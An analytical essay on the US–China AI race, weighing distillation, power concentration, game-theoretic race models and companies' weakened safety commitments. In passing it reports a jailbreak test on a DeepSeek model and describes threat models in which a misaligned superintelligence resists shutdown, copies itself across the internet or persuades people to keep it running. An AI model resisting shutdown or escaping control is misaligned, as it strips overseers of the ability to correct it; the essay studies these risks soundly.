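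Not everyone thinks China needs American models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by someone who works at the AI company Zyphra, explains that laboratories distil because it is far cheaper and easier than paying experts to write training data. China has plenty of experts who could do that work. Distilled data also mostly helps start training. The big gains come later, when a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and developers reward it for getting them right. On this view, losing access to American models would make Chinese progress more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

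A test of this disagreement may be under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now obtain 90 to 99 per cent less data, although it expects them to find ways round the barriers. If the barriers hold, Chinese models should fall further behind only if their progress depended on distillation.

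Chinese companies might also become less dependent on American models before anyone slows down. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that each generation of American models they distil leaves them with lasting gains. A company whose AI can do AI research no longer needs a leader to follow, and MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic has accused of distilling its models, already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

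Ideas spread even when nobody copies a model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months from limited public information. Several laboratories likewise followed OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, with similar models. Once one laboratory has shown that something works, others know that it is worth attempting. A leader that slows down makes fewer such demonstrations, but its rivals can still learn from the ones it has already made.

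Fear of America may also be speeding China up. Alexander says that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America, and that American restraint might strengthen the people there who want caution. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, just after the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for those in China arguing for safeguards.

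But a slowdown could equally look like an opportunity to a rival. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader and a laggard each decide whether to race. Their choices depend on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both pause, both race, both want to pause but neither trusts the other, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, not when it runs short of chips. The two players are imaginary, so the model doesn't show whether China's leaders see the danger that way.

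Before Chinese models were nearly as good as they are now, a user called DMMF on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the common assumption that China would build AGI if Western organisations stopped, pointing to its trouble with chips, its record in research and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the Communist Party. One person who had spent almost a decade in China replied that Beijing's talk of safety meant little because it had nothing to give up. Another said the answer depended on the time allowed, since China very likely couldn't build AGI in a year but probably could in a century. The doubts about Chinese research now look much weaker, but the point about time still holds. It applies to every slow-down, because China's ability to go on alone matters only if it can reach an important level of capability before America resumes.

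### Whether a Chinese victory would be worse than the added danger

Even if slowing down were certain to lose the lead, the race objection would work only if China's arriving first would be worse than the harm done by hurrying.

Authoritarian governments have always depended on police and soldiers, some of whom could refuse to watch, arrest or shoot people. Anthropic fears that powerful AI could do their work instead. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and better AI would make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. A government that no longer needed the loyalty of its police and soldiers might never fall. Amodei adds that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A permanent dictatorship over much of the world would be bad enough to weigh against even a catastrophe.

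Amodei also expects Chinese developers to run alignment risks that he says American companies are "carefully preventing". The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this overstates the American companies' care. There is some evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care, but it is limited. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. That test shows how easily a criminal could get help from the model, but it is weaker evidence about whether its makers could keep control of a much more capable one.

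One reply is that American power would carry similar dangers. The check that Anthropic fears losing in China also exists in democracies. An American president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need officials and soldiers to cooperate, and AI that could replace them would remove that check. A company that owned such a system might be able to seize power without a president. Altman has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI, along with losing control of it. People outside America may also be uneasy about how its leaders would use a lead in AI. In Transformer's summary of a strategy Amodei proposed in 2024, democratic allies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either adopt liberal democracy and share the benefits or face a superior army.

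The usual answer is that America has elections, courts, a free press and several competing AI companies, while China has one ruling party. In the DMMF discussion, one person suggested that China might be a better steward of global safety than America. Another asked whether anyone could openly argue the reverse on a Chinese forum. The first, who had taught at a Chinese university, replied that the list of forbidden subjects was short and did not include AI risk. Even if that is right, the list does include criticism of the Party and its leader, whose use of AI would most need criticising. The comparison favours America, but by less than the words "democracy" and "dictatorship" suggest. America's advantage depends on how well its institutions would restrain someone who had the new system, which they have never had to do.

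The race objection assumes that building advanced AI first brings lasting power over others, which many people dispute. It also assumes that somebody would control the system, which others doubt. Bauschard accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei leaves out the steps between having a better model and dominating the world. Drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, and a high test score provides none of these. A cyberattack that America could neither detect nor recover from would be a serious advantage, but the danger would lie in that particular ability, and a lead on a general ranking would not be enough.

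Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that among users of Cursor, a popular programming tool, the most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025, and no laboratory stayed on top for long. This is fairly weak evidence against a race that one winner settles for good, because programmers switching between similar products reveal little about what would happen if one country had AI that could improve itself. Anthropic thinks that advantages will compound, because more computing power leads to better methods and better AI helps build still better AI. On China's strategy of following fast, Alexander similarly argues that a lead in robots and drones would no longer look impressive if America reached superintelligence first.

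Nobody has observed such a process, so both sides are extrapolating. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter makes sense only if a lead compounds until it is decisive. Anthropic itself expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

Losing a lead could be dangerous even if the lead is not decisive. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, distinguish definite races, which end with a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, which never end. Their example of an indefinite race is the competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. Each country could eventually reverse any advantage the other gained, but both feared being weaker at any moment, because the other might attack. Prasad and Welch think AI competition is like this. If China caught up but expected to fall behind again, Xi Jinping might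 decide that this was his last chance to take Taiwan.

The same reasoning counts against a large American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A country is tempted to strike when it expects its position to get worse. Beijing could expect that after a brief period of parity or if the American lead kept growing, so the risk of war is not a clear reason to hurry.

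Whether a slow-down is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of a technical catastrophe and how much it raises the chance that China arrives first. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units, and stopping alone for two years would lower its chance by 5 percentage points but raise China's chance of arriving first by 50 points. Stopping would then save 5 units on average, and it would be a mistake if a Chinese victory were more than 10 units worse than an American one. If a six-week delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a point and raise China's chance of arriving first by one point, it would save only half a unit, but it would be a mistake only if a Chinese victory were more than 50 units worse. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be 30 units worse, including any added loss from Chinese developers being more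 careless, should therefore oppose the two-year stop and support the six-week delay.

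## The argument that it does not matter who builds it

The race objection compares an American victory with a Chinese one, which makes sense only if the winner can control what it has built. Many people who want to settle the technical question first doubt that it could. They argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its maker as much as the rival, and that nobody now knows how to control one, so neither side would gain by winning. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a critic who calls it a "suicide race". Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, a suicide race makes both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Grace made a similar point in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a May 2023 essay for Time, where she wrote that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

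If this argument is right, a country gains nothing by building a superintelligence before its rival does. Whether the argument is right depends mostly on how likely a disaster is.

### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, make the strongest version of this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth, including the people who built it.

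Part of their reasoning concerns training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the book on this point. Developers reward a system for what it does, but they mostly don't know why it does it, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. The system may behave very differently once it is deployed. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would also have a strong reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could achieve almost nothing once off. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It would not have to hate people to harm them, and Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who builds a hydroelectric plant and floods an anthill without malice towards ants.

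An American superintelligence with the wrong aims would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. But the conclusion that nobody would benefit from winning the race depends almost entirely on the premise that nobody could control the first superintelligence. People who are nearly certain of this have little reason to care who builds it, but those who think only that control might well fail still have to consider what would happen if it succeeded.

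### What winning is worth

A short calculation shows how far the argument reaches. Give a disaster the value 0, and give one's own success, meaning a superintelligence that one's own side builds and controls, the value 1. The rival's success has some value v, which is 0.5 for someone who would place it halfway between the two. Let p be the chance of disaster, and suppose for now that it is the same whoever builds. Winning the race is then worth 1 − p on average, and losing it is worth (1 − p)v. The difference between them is the value of winning:

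(1 − p) − (1 − p)v = (1 − p)(1 − v)

| Chance of disaster (p) | Value of winning if v = 0 | if v = 0.5 | if v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

With v at 0.5, winning is worth 0.45 more than losing if the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and 0.05 more if it is 90 per cent. This advantage shrinks steadily as the danger grows, but reaches zero only when disaster is certain. Even at 90 per cent, winning is worth 0.10 and losing 0.05, so a country that could do nothing to stop the race would still prefer to win it.

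Each figure in the table is also the largest increase in the chance of disaster worth accepting to turn a certain defeat into a certain victory. Someone with v at 0.5 should be willing to add up to 45 percentage points if the risk starts at 10 per cent, but no more than 5 if it starts at 90 per cent. A v of 0.5 is therefore a less moderate view than it looks, because it means judging a rival's victory to be half as bad as the disaster.

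People disagree greatly about v. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a theory of international relations in which states care above all about their own survival. Such a state considers being at an adversary's mercy as bad as human extinction, so its v is 0. The cold war slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues find in a 2025 paper on AI strategy, implies a v of 0 or even lower. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. According to Katzke and Futerman, he thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Someone who considers disaster a hundred times worse than defeat has a v of 0.99, so winning is worth less than 0.01 to them even at a 10 per cent risk.

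Winning is also worth little if it doesn't give the winner much power over the loser. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that no single step in capability may be enough for dominance. A country might need AI at level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15. Mateusz points out that America failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. He adds that an AI could be capable of wrecking civilisation but not of reliably putting one country in charge of it. A race to build such an AI would be dangerous and offer little reward, even if the chance of disaster were well below 90 per cent.

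Grace's essay suggests another case in which v is high. She writes that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, although the researchers and investors involved might care a great deal. In a race between two American companies, v may thus be close to 1 for the public but much lower for each company. The argument that it doesn't matter who builds it is therefore a better reply to a company that cites a competitor in the same city than to a government that cites China.

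### Arguments that need less certainty

Several writers argue against racing without claiming that disaster is nearly certain. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control. They start from race supporters' assumption that the first superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other military, including those with nuclear weapons. Anything that powerful would threaten its owner's survival if it escaped. It would probably also be hard to control. If the advantage grew gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or attack, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. That would leave little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

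This argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Supporters of a race can't easily reject that assumption, because it is their main reason for racing. But many people who want America to stay ahead don't assume this. They want better factories or a stronger army, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

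Their argument also doesn't show that the danger outweighs the prize. In one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the superintelligence.

That example leaves out two other dangers they discuss: a war started by rivals who expect to lose the race, and a seizure of power at home. To win, a state has to avoid war, keep control of the system and preserve its own institutions. Moderate risks can add up to a poor chance of success. With an invented 80 per cent chance of managing each, for example, the state would have only about a 51 per cent chance of managing all three.

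The triple risk in Rendall and colleagues' title is being overtaken by the rival, triggering a war and losing control of the AI. They grant that none of their scenarios is certain, but they think it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if it is probably unfounded. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that America should hold back while China races. For that, they also rely on the claim that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, America may be able to avoid a race by not provoking one. If China were already racing as fast as it could, American restraint would reduce the danger much less.

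Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They begin with a table of payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. With these payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever the other does.

They change this table in three steps. They cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of the added dangers. They cut the payoff from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because that country may not achieve dominance. They raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when neither races, mainly because of the benefits of cooperation. In the final table, a country should hold back if its rival does, since 5 is more than 3, but it should still race if its rival races, since 1 is more than 0.

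The first step, which adds the dangers of a two-sided race, does not by itself change the best move. Racing still has the higher payoff whatever the other side chooses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, but the order still favors racing. The best move changes when doubt about the prize and the gains from cooperation are also included.

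The argument depends on a country being able to influence what its rival does. The paper leaves open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, on the grounds that such certainty is unrealistic. The paper also acknowledges that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. Its table leaves out this difference, which would strengthen the case against racing.

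Grace makes the most limited claim. She writes that rushing "can" be the losing move, depending on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. It also depends on how much the danger grows when others speed up, and how they respond. Her argument holds only if the danger is shared and slower work is safer. She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might decide to sprint.

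### Builders who differ in care

The man on the ice could be right about Bob. The formula has assumed that the chance of disaster is the same whoever wins, but defenders of the race often say that a careful American company would be more likely to keep control than a hasty Chinese one. If the risks differ, the value of winning is:

(1 − own p) − (1 − rival's p)v

If v stays at 0.5 and the rival has a 90 per cent chance of disaster, winning is worth 0.05 (0.10 − 0.05) to a builder whose own chance is also 90 per cent, and 0.15 (0.20 − 0.05) to one whose chance is 80 per cent. A modest difference in care triples the value of winning. A high level of danger therefore shifts importance from the builder's nationality to its competence, but does not by itself make the builder unimportant.

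The same calculation can favour the rival. If one's own chance of disaster is 90 per cent and the rival's is 70 per cent, winning is worth 0.10 − 0.15, or −0.05, so losing is better. With v at 0.5, this happens whenever the rival is more than twice as likely to keep control. Someone who wants America to win because it is more careful should therefore want it to lose if it turns out to be much less careful, though few people in this debate say so.

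In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in AI on safety grounds. As Rendall and colleagues describe it, he thought a "healthy lead" would give America time to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and the strength to oversee an international safety regime afterward. In response, Rendall and colleagues again point to the risks of war and of dictatorship at home. They also doubt that Washington would use the lead for safety, because the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

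Their last objection seems the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan. A lead gives a developer time to be careful, but it reduces the danger only if the developer uses the time that way. The published evidence that American companies are safer is also limited, as the comparison with Chinese laboratories showed. Each side can sincerely believe it is the careful one, and at least one of them may be wrong.

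The assumption that a loss of control would harm everyone equally is safer for a superintelligence that kills everyone than for smaller failures. A swarm of agents that disabled one country's banks might not affect the other country's. The Hugging Face break-in hurt an outside company as well as OpenAI. A loss of control that harms a rival more than the system's maker is easier to imagine with less capable systems, so the argument doesn't automatically extend from superintelligence to every dangerous model before it.

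### How likely disaster is

Few AI researchers think disaster is nearly certain. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 of them, which she describes in her Time essay, nearly half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later survey of over 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome. Median estimates for extinction are often about 5 per cent. The paper adopts an estimate of 15 per cent for the broader risk of catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control, and warns that such estimates are very uncertain.

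With v at 0.5, the value of winning is 0.475 at a 5 per cent risk and 0.425 at 15 per cent. At face value, these figures mean that most of the prize is still there, but the surveys don't quite measure p. They cover advanced AI in general, while p is the chance of disaster if somebody builds a superintelligence, perhaps in a hurry. The respondents are experts on AI but have no record of predicting such events. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

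Someone torn between the two views can average their probabilities of disaster, because the value of winning falls linearly as p rises. Suppose they think it equally likely that Yudkowsky and Soares are right to put the chance of disaster at 99 per cent and that the true figure is 5 per cent. Their overall p is then 52 per cent and, with v at 0.5, winning is worth 0.24. That is about half of what it would be worth if p were 5 per cent, but still well above zero.

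Defenders of racing also argue that although nobody now knows how to control a superintelligence, whoever builds one will know more than anyone does today. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the argument, stronger models give alignment researchers something closer to a superintelligence to study, and may also do alignment research themselves. OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in 2023, based on an automated alignment researcher of about human ability, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

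The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the knowledge arriving in time. If capability leaps ahead suddenly, as Katzke and Futerman expect in any race that ends in a decisive advantage, a nearly superintelligent system may not have long to help its makers prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even perfect alignment would leave other dangers, including war, a seizure of power, and people handing over so many decisions to AI that they no longer run their own societies. p should be higher if disaster is defined more broadly to include these outcomes. But some of them are less bad than extinction, so counting them all as 0 exaggerates the case against racing.

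### Stopping alone and stopping together

Suppose that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and p is 99 per cent. With v at 0.5, a country that wins gets 0.01 on average. If it drops out and the rival builds instead, it gets 0.005. Winning is then worth almost nothing, but dropping out and letting the rival win doesn't save anyone either.

On this view, nobody should build it at all. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium and said governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think such enforcement would rarely be necessary, because governments that understood the danger would not want to build the technology once they trusted their rivals not to.

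The strongest reply from defenders of the race is that a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and remains exposed to whatever its rival builds. Holding back may still help, since a rival that learns from the leader could slow down too, and a rival that feels less threatened might hurry less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the second effect. Neither effect follows from the claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, so the case for stopping alone needs separate evidence about how the rival would respond.

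A joint halt can be justified on weaker assumptions. Katzke and Futerman give illustrative payoffs of 10 to each country if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 2 to a lone racer whose rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the threshold is one in three. Neither set of payoffs is based on evidence, but under both, an agreement could be worthwhile even if the parties could check compliance only imperfectly.

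Winning safely may not end the danger either, because the loser could still build its own superintelligence. The formula leaves out this risk because it covers the race only until somebody succeeds. If each of two projects had an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance that at least one would go wrong would be 19 per cent. The winner could avoid the second risk only by stopping the loser's project or making it safe. Roussel and colleagues list this omission among the limitations of their model, in which the race also ends with the first superintelligence.

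The model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute quantifies the difference between stopping alone and stopping together. Each side either races, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to take every precaution, which removes that risk but makes it less likely to win. This assumption favours pausing, since real precautions might fail. In one version, the two sides are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and capability largely decides who wins. If the rival also pauses, pausing is the better choice once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, with both compared to a defeat without disaster. If the rival races, the threshold rises to about 8.9 times.

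A side should pause along with its rival if v, the value it places on the rival's safe victory, is at least 0.61, but should pause alone only if v is at least about 0.9. A lead lowers the threshold for pausing alone. It is about 0.75 for a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning when both sides choose the same pace. A v of 0.75 still implies a much more relaxed view of a Chinese victory than Bessent's or Amodei's.

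## How competition changes the technical risk

Anyone who weighs an American victory against a Chinese one needs to estimate the chance of disaster. That chance depends on both the technology and how carefully people build it, and a rival can change how careful they are, as happened when the minister in the reactor example cancelled the tests.

### How a rival can make developers less careful

A close rival leaves developers less time for testing. New technologies tend to be most dangerous just after they come into use, before people have learnt how they fail. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a paper on technology races between states, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe mention that the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, and that flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The military was also training far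 more pilots than before, so haste explains only part of that figure.

Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about the biological risks of its models. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish (Anthropic, 2026). A developer without rivals would have the same difficulty if it were in a hurry, but it could more easily wait for the results.

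Competition can also draw money and staff away from safety, since an engineer who checks a model could be improving one instead. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic admits that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This shows that the temptation exists, but not how much money is diverted from safety as a result. If Scott Alexander is right that complying with state safety laws costs about 1 per cent of a training run, companies can still pay for ordinary testing while competing. Alignment research is easier to cut, because it could use almost any amount of computing power and nobody can say how much is enough.

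Competition also encourages companies to keep safety findings secret. A company that discovers why its models deceive people would help every developer by publishing the explanation, but doing so might also reveal how it trains its models. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but reserves the right to redact passages, partly to protect its intellectual property.

Finally, competition gives companies and governments a reason to resist regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race and deal with the problems afterwards. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national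 security. Abiri sees something similar in China, which dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in 2023 but kept its security assessments and censorship. He acknowledges that the evidence about China's motives is circumstantial. Amid this rivalry, countries have mostly produced declarations, and the only binding commitment in the one signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain was to meet again.

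The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if the lead gained by deregulating lasts, if safety rules slow developers significantly, and if coming first improves security more than hasty deployment harms it. Abiri rejects all three premises. He argues that a lead would not last, noting that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, despite America's large advantage in computing power. He also expects hasty deployment to give America's adversaries tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

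Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. A British scheme that lets financial companies test new products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median review of a new drug in America fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But both examples compare good regulation with worse regulation, not with no regulation. He also gives counterexamples. America's Dodd-Frank Act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months, nearly as long as America's average lead over China in AI. Once the paperwork was standard, most later Chinese models passed within weeks. A sensible testing rule may therefore delay a developer very little, but a rule meant to slow development can't be defended on those grounds.

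### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Without such rules, each developer decides for itself how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that decision. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the risk then depends only on that team's s. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

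A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If v is again the value a team places on a rival's safe victory, then e = 1 − v. At e = 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, the least able team possible could match the most able by dropping every precaution. When µ is 5, the outcome depends mostly on ability.

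Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.595). The other team has the same incentive, so each keeps lowering its safety until a further cut would no longer raise its expected payoff.

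A little algebra shows where they stop. Suppose both teams are at safety level s and one considers a further small cut, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and the other team's winning is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. Against this, the team would have won anyway half the time, and in those cases its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when

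s = µ / 2e

With µ and e at 1, both teams settle at s = 0.5. Each still has an even chance of winning, so neither has gained anything by cutting precautions. But the chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team can do better by restoring its precautions alone, because it would then lose the race too often.

With n teams, the safety level is µ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

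What the teams know also matters. If each knows its own capability but not the others', able teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everything, the ablest team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3, since the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake a more careful leader. For µ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

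| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Today developers can compare themselves on public tests every few weeks, so the last column is probably more realistic. But more knowledge doesn't always make the race more dangerous, because when enmity is 0.5, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself.

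The effect of extra teams also has an exception. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

None of these percentages is an estimate about real AI. The model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slower. A team without rivals would therefore choose to be safe, so all the risk in the model comes from the race. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a patient team with no competitors could still cause a disaster, and the model cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

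In this model, a person's attitude to a rival can change the danger itself. In the earlier calculation of what winning is worth, v affected only how much someone should want to win, and p, the chance of disaster, stayed fixed. Here a lower v means more enmity (a higher e), which leads to fewer precautions. When Scott Bessent says that nothing else will matter if China wins, he is describing an e close to 1. If American developers believe him, they have more reason to cut corners.

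### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer, so that even hasty developers do less harm, can backfire. In their model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learnt enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but also carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk, unless the other state ends the race first.

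In one example, losing is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster, one state starts a step ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state tries it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20 per cent, both states hold back while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 per cent, both immediately use the most powerful version they have. Between those levels, the laggard waits, but both use the powerful version if they draw level.

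Suppose that safety research reduces this risk from 22 to 16 per cent. At 22 per cent, under the paper's settings, the leader has a 57 per cent chance of mastering the technology before the laggard catches up, in which case there is no danger. In the other 43 per cent of cases, both states turn to the weaker version, which leads to disaster about 9 per cent of the time. The overall chance of disaster is therefore about 4 per cent. At 16 per cent, the leader deploys the powerful version immediately, and the overall chance rises to about 17 per cent. The research makes disaster more than four times as likely, even though each use is safer. Further safety improvements would then lower the overall chance, but even at 6 per cent the race would be riskier than it was at 22.

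This effect, called risk compensation, occurs only if the states had been avoiding the most dangerous version, because a state that already uses it can only benefit from making it safer. They must also have a weaker version that carries little risk and works moderately well. Stafford and colleagues proved the result for two evenly matched states, and their numerical tests suggest that it usually holds when one is ahead. The effect is less likely when enmity is high, because bitter rivals tend to use their riskiest technology anyway.

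Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as a real-life example. Major military powers have so far refrained from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, but a partial improvement might persuade these powers that the weapons are safe enough. Similarly, a company that doesn't trust a model enough to use it in its own research might start doing so once a new alignment method makes the model look acceptable. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a method until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making less powerful versions safer. They do not conclude that people should stop working on safety.

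The paper also suggests that a large lead can be dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by gambling, the laggard waits and a gap is safer than a tie. But a fairly capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader will cut corners because it has no better chance of winning, and the leader may then hurry to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader is safest when far ahead if all capabilities are known. They assume that the ablest team always wins, whereas Stafford and colleagues let a laggard win by luck. Whether a wider American lead would make AI safer therefore depends partly on whether Chinese developers could win from behind. In both models, lowering enmity reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged.

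### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's rules, from 2023, required it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions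 to avoid slowing development*.

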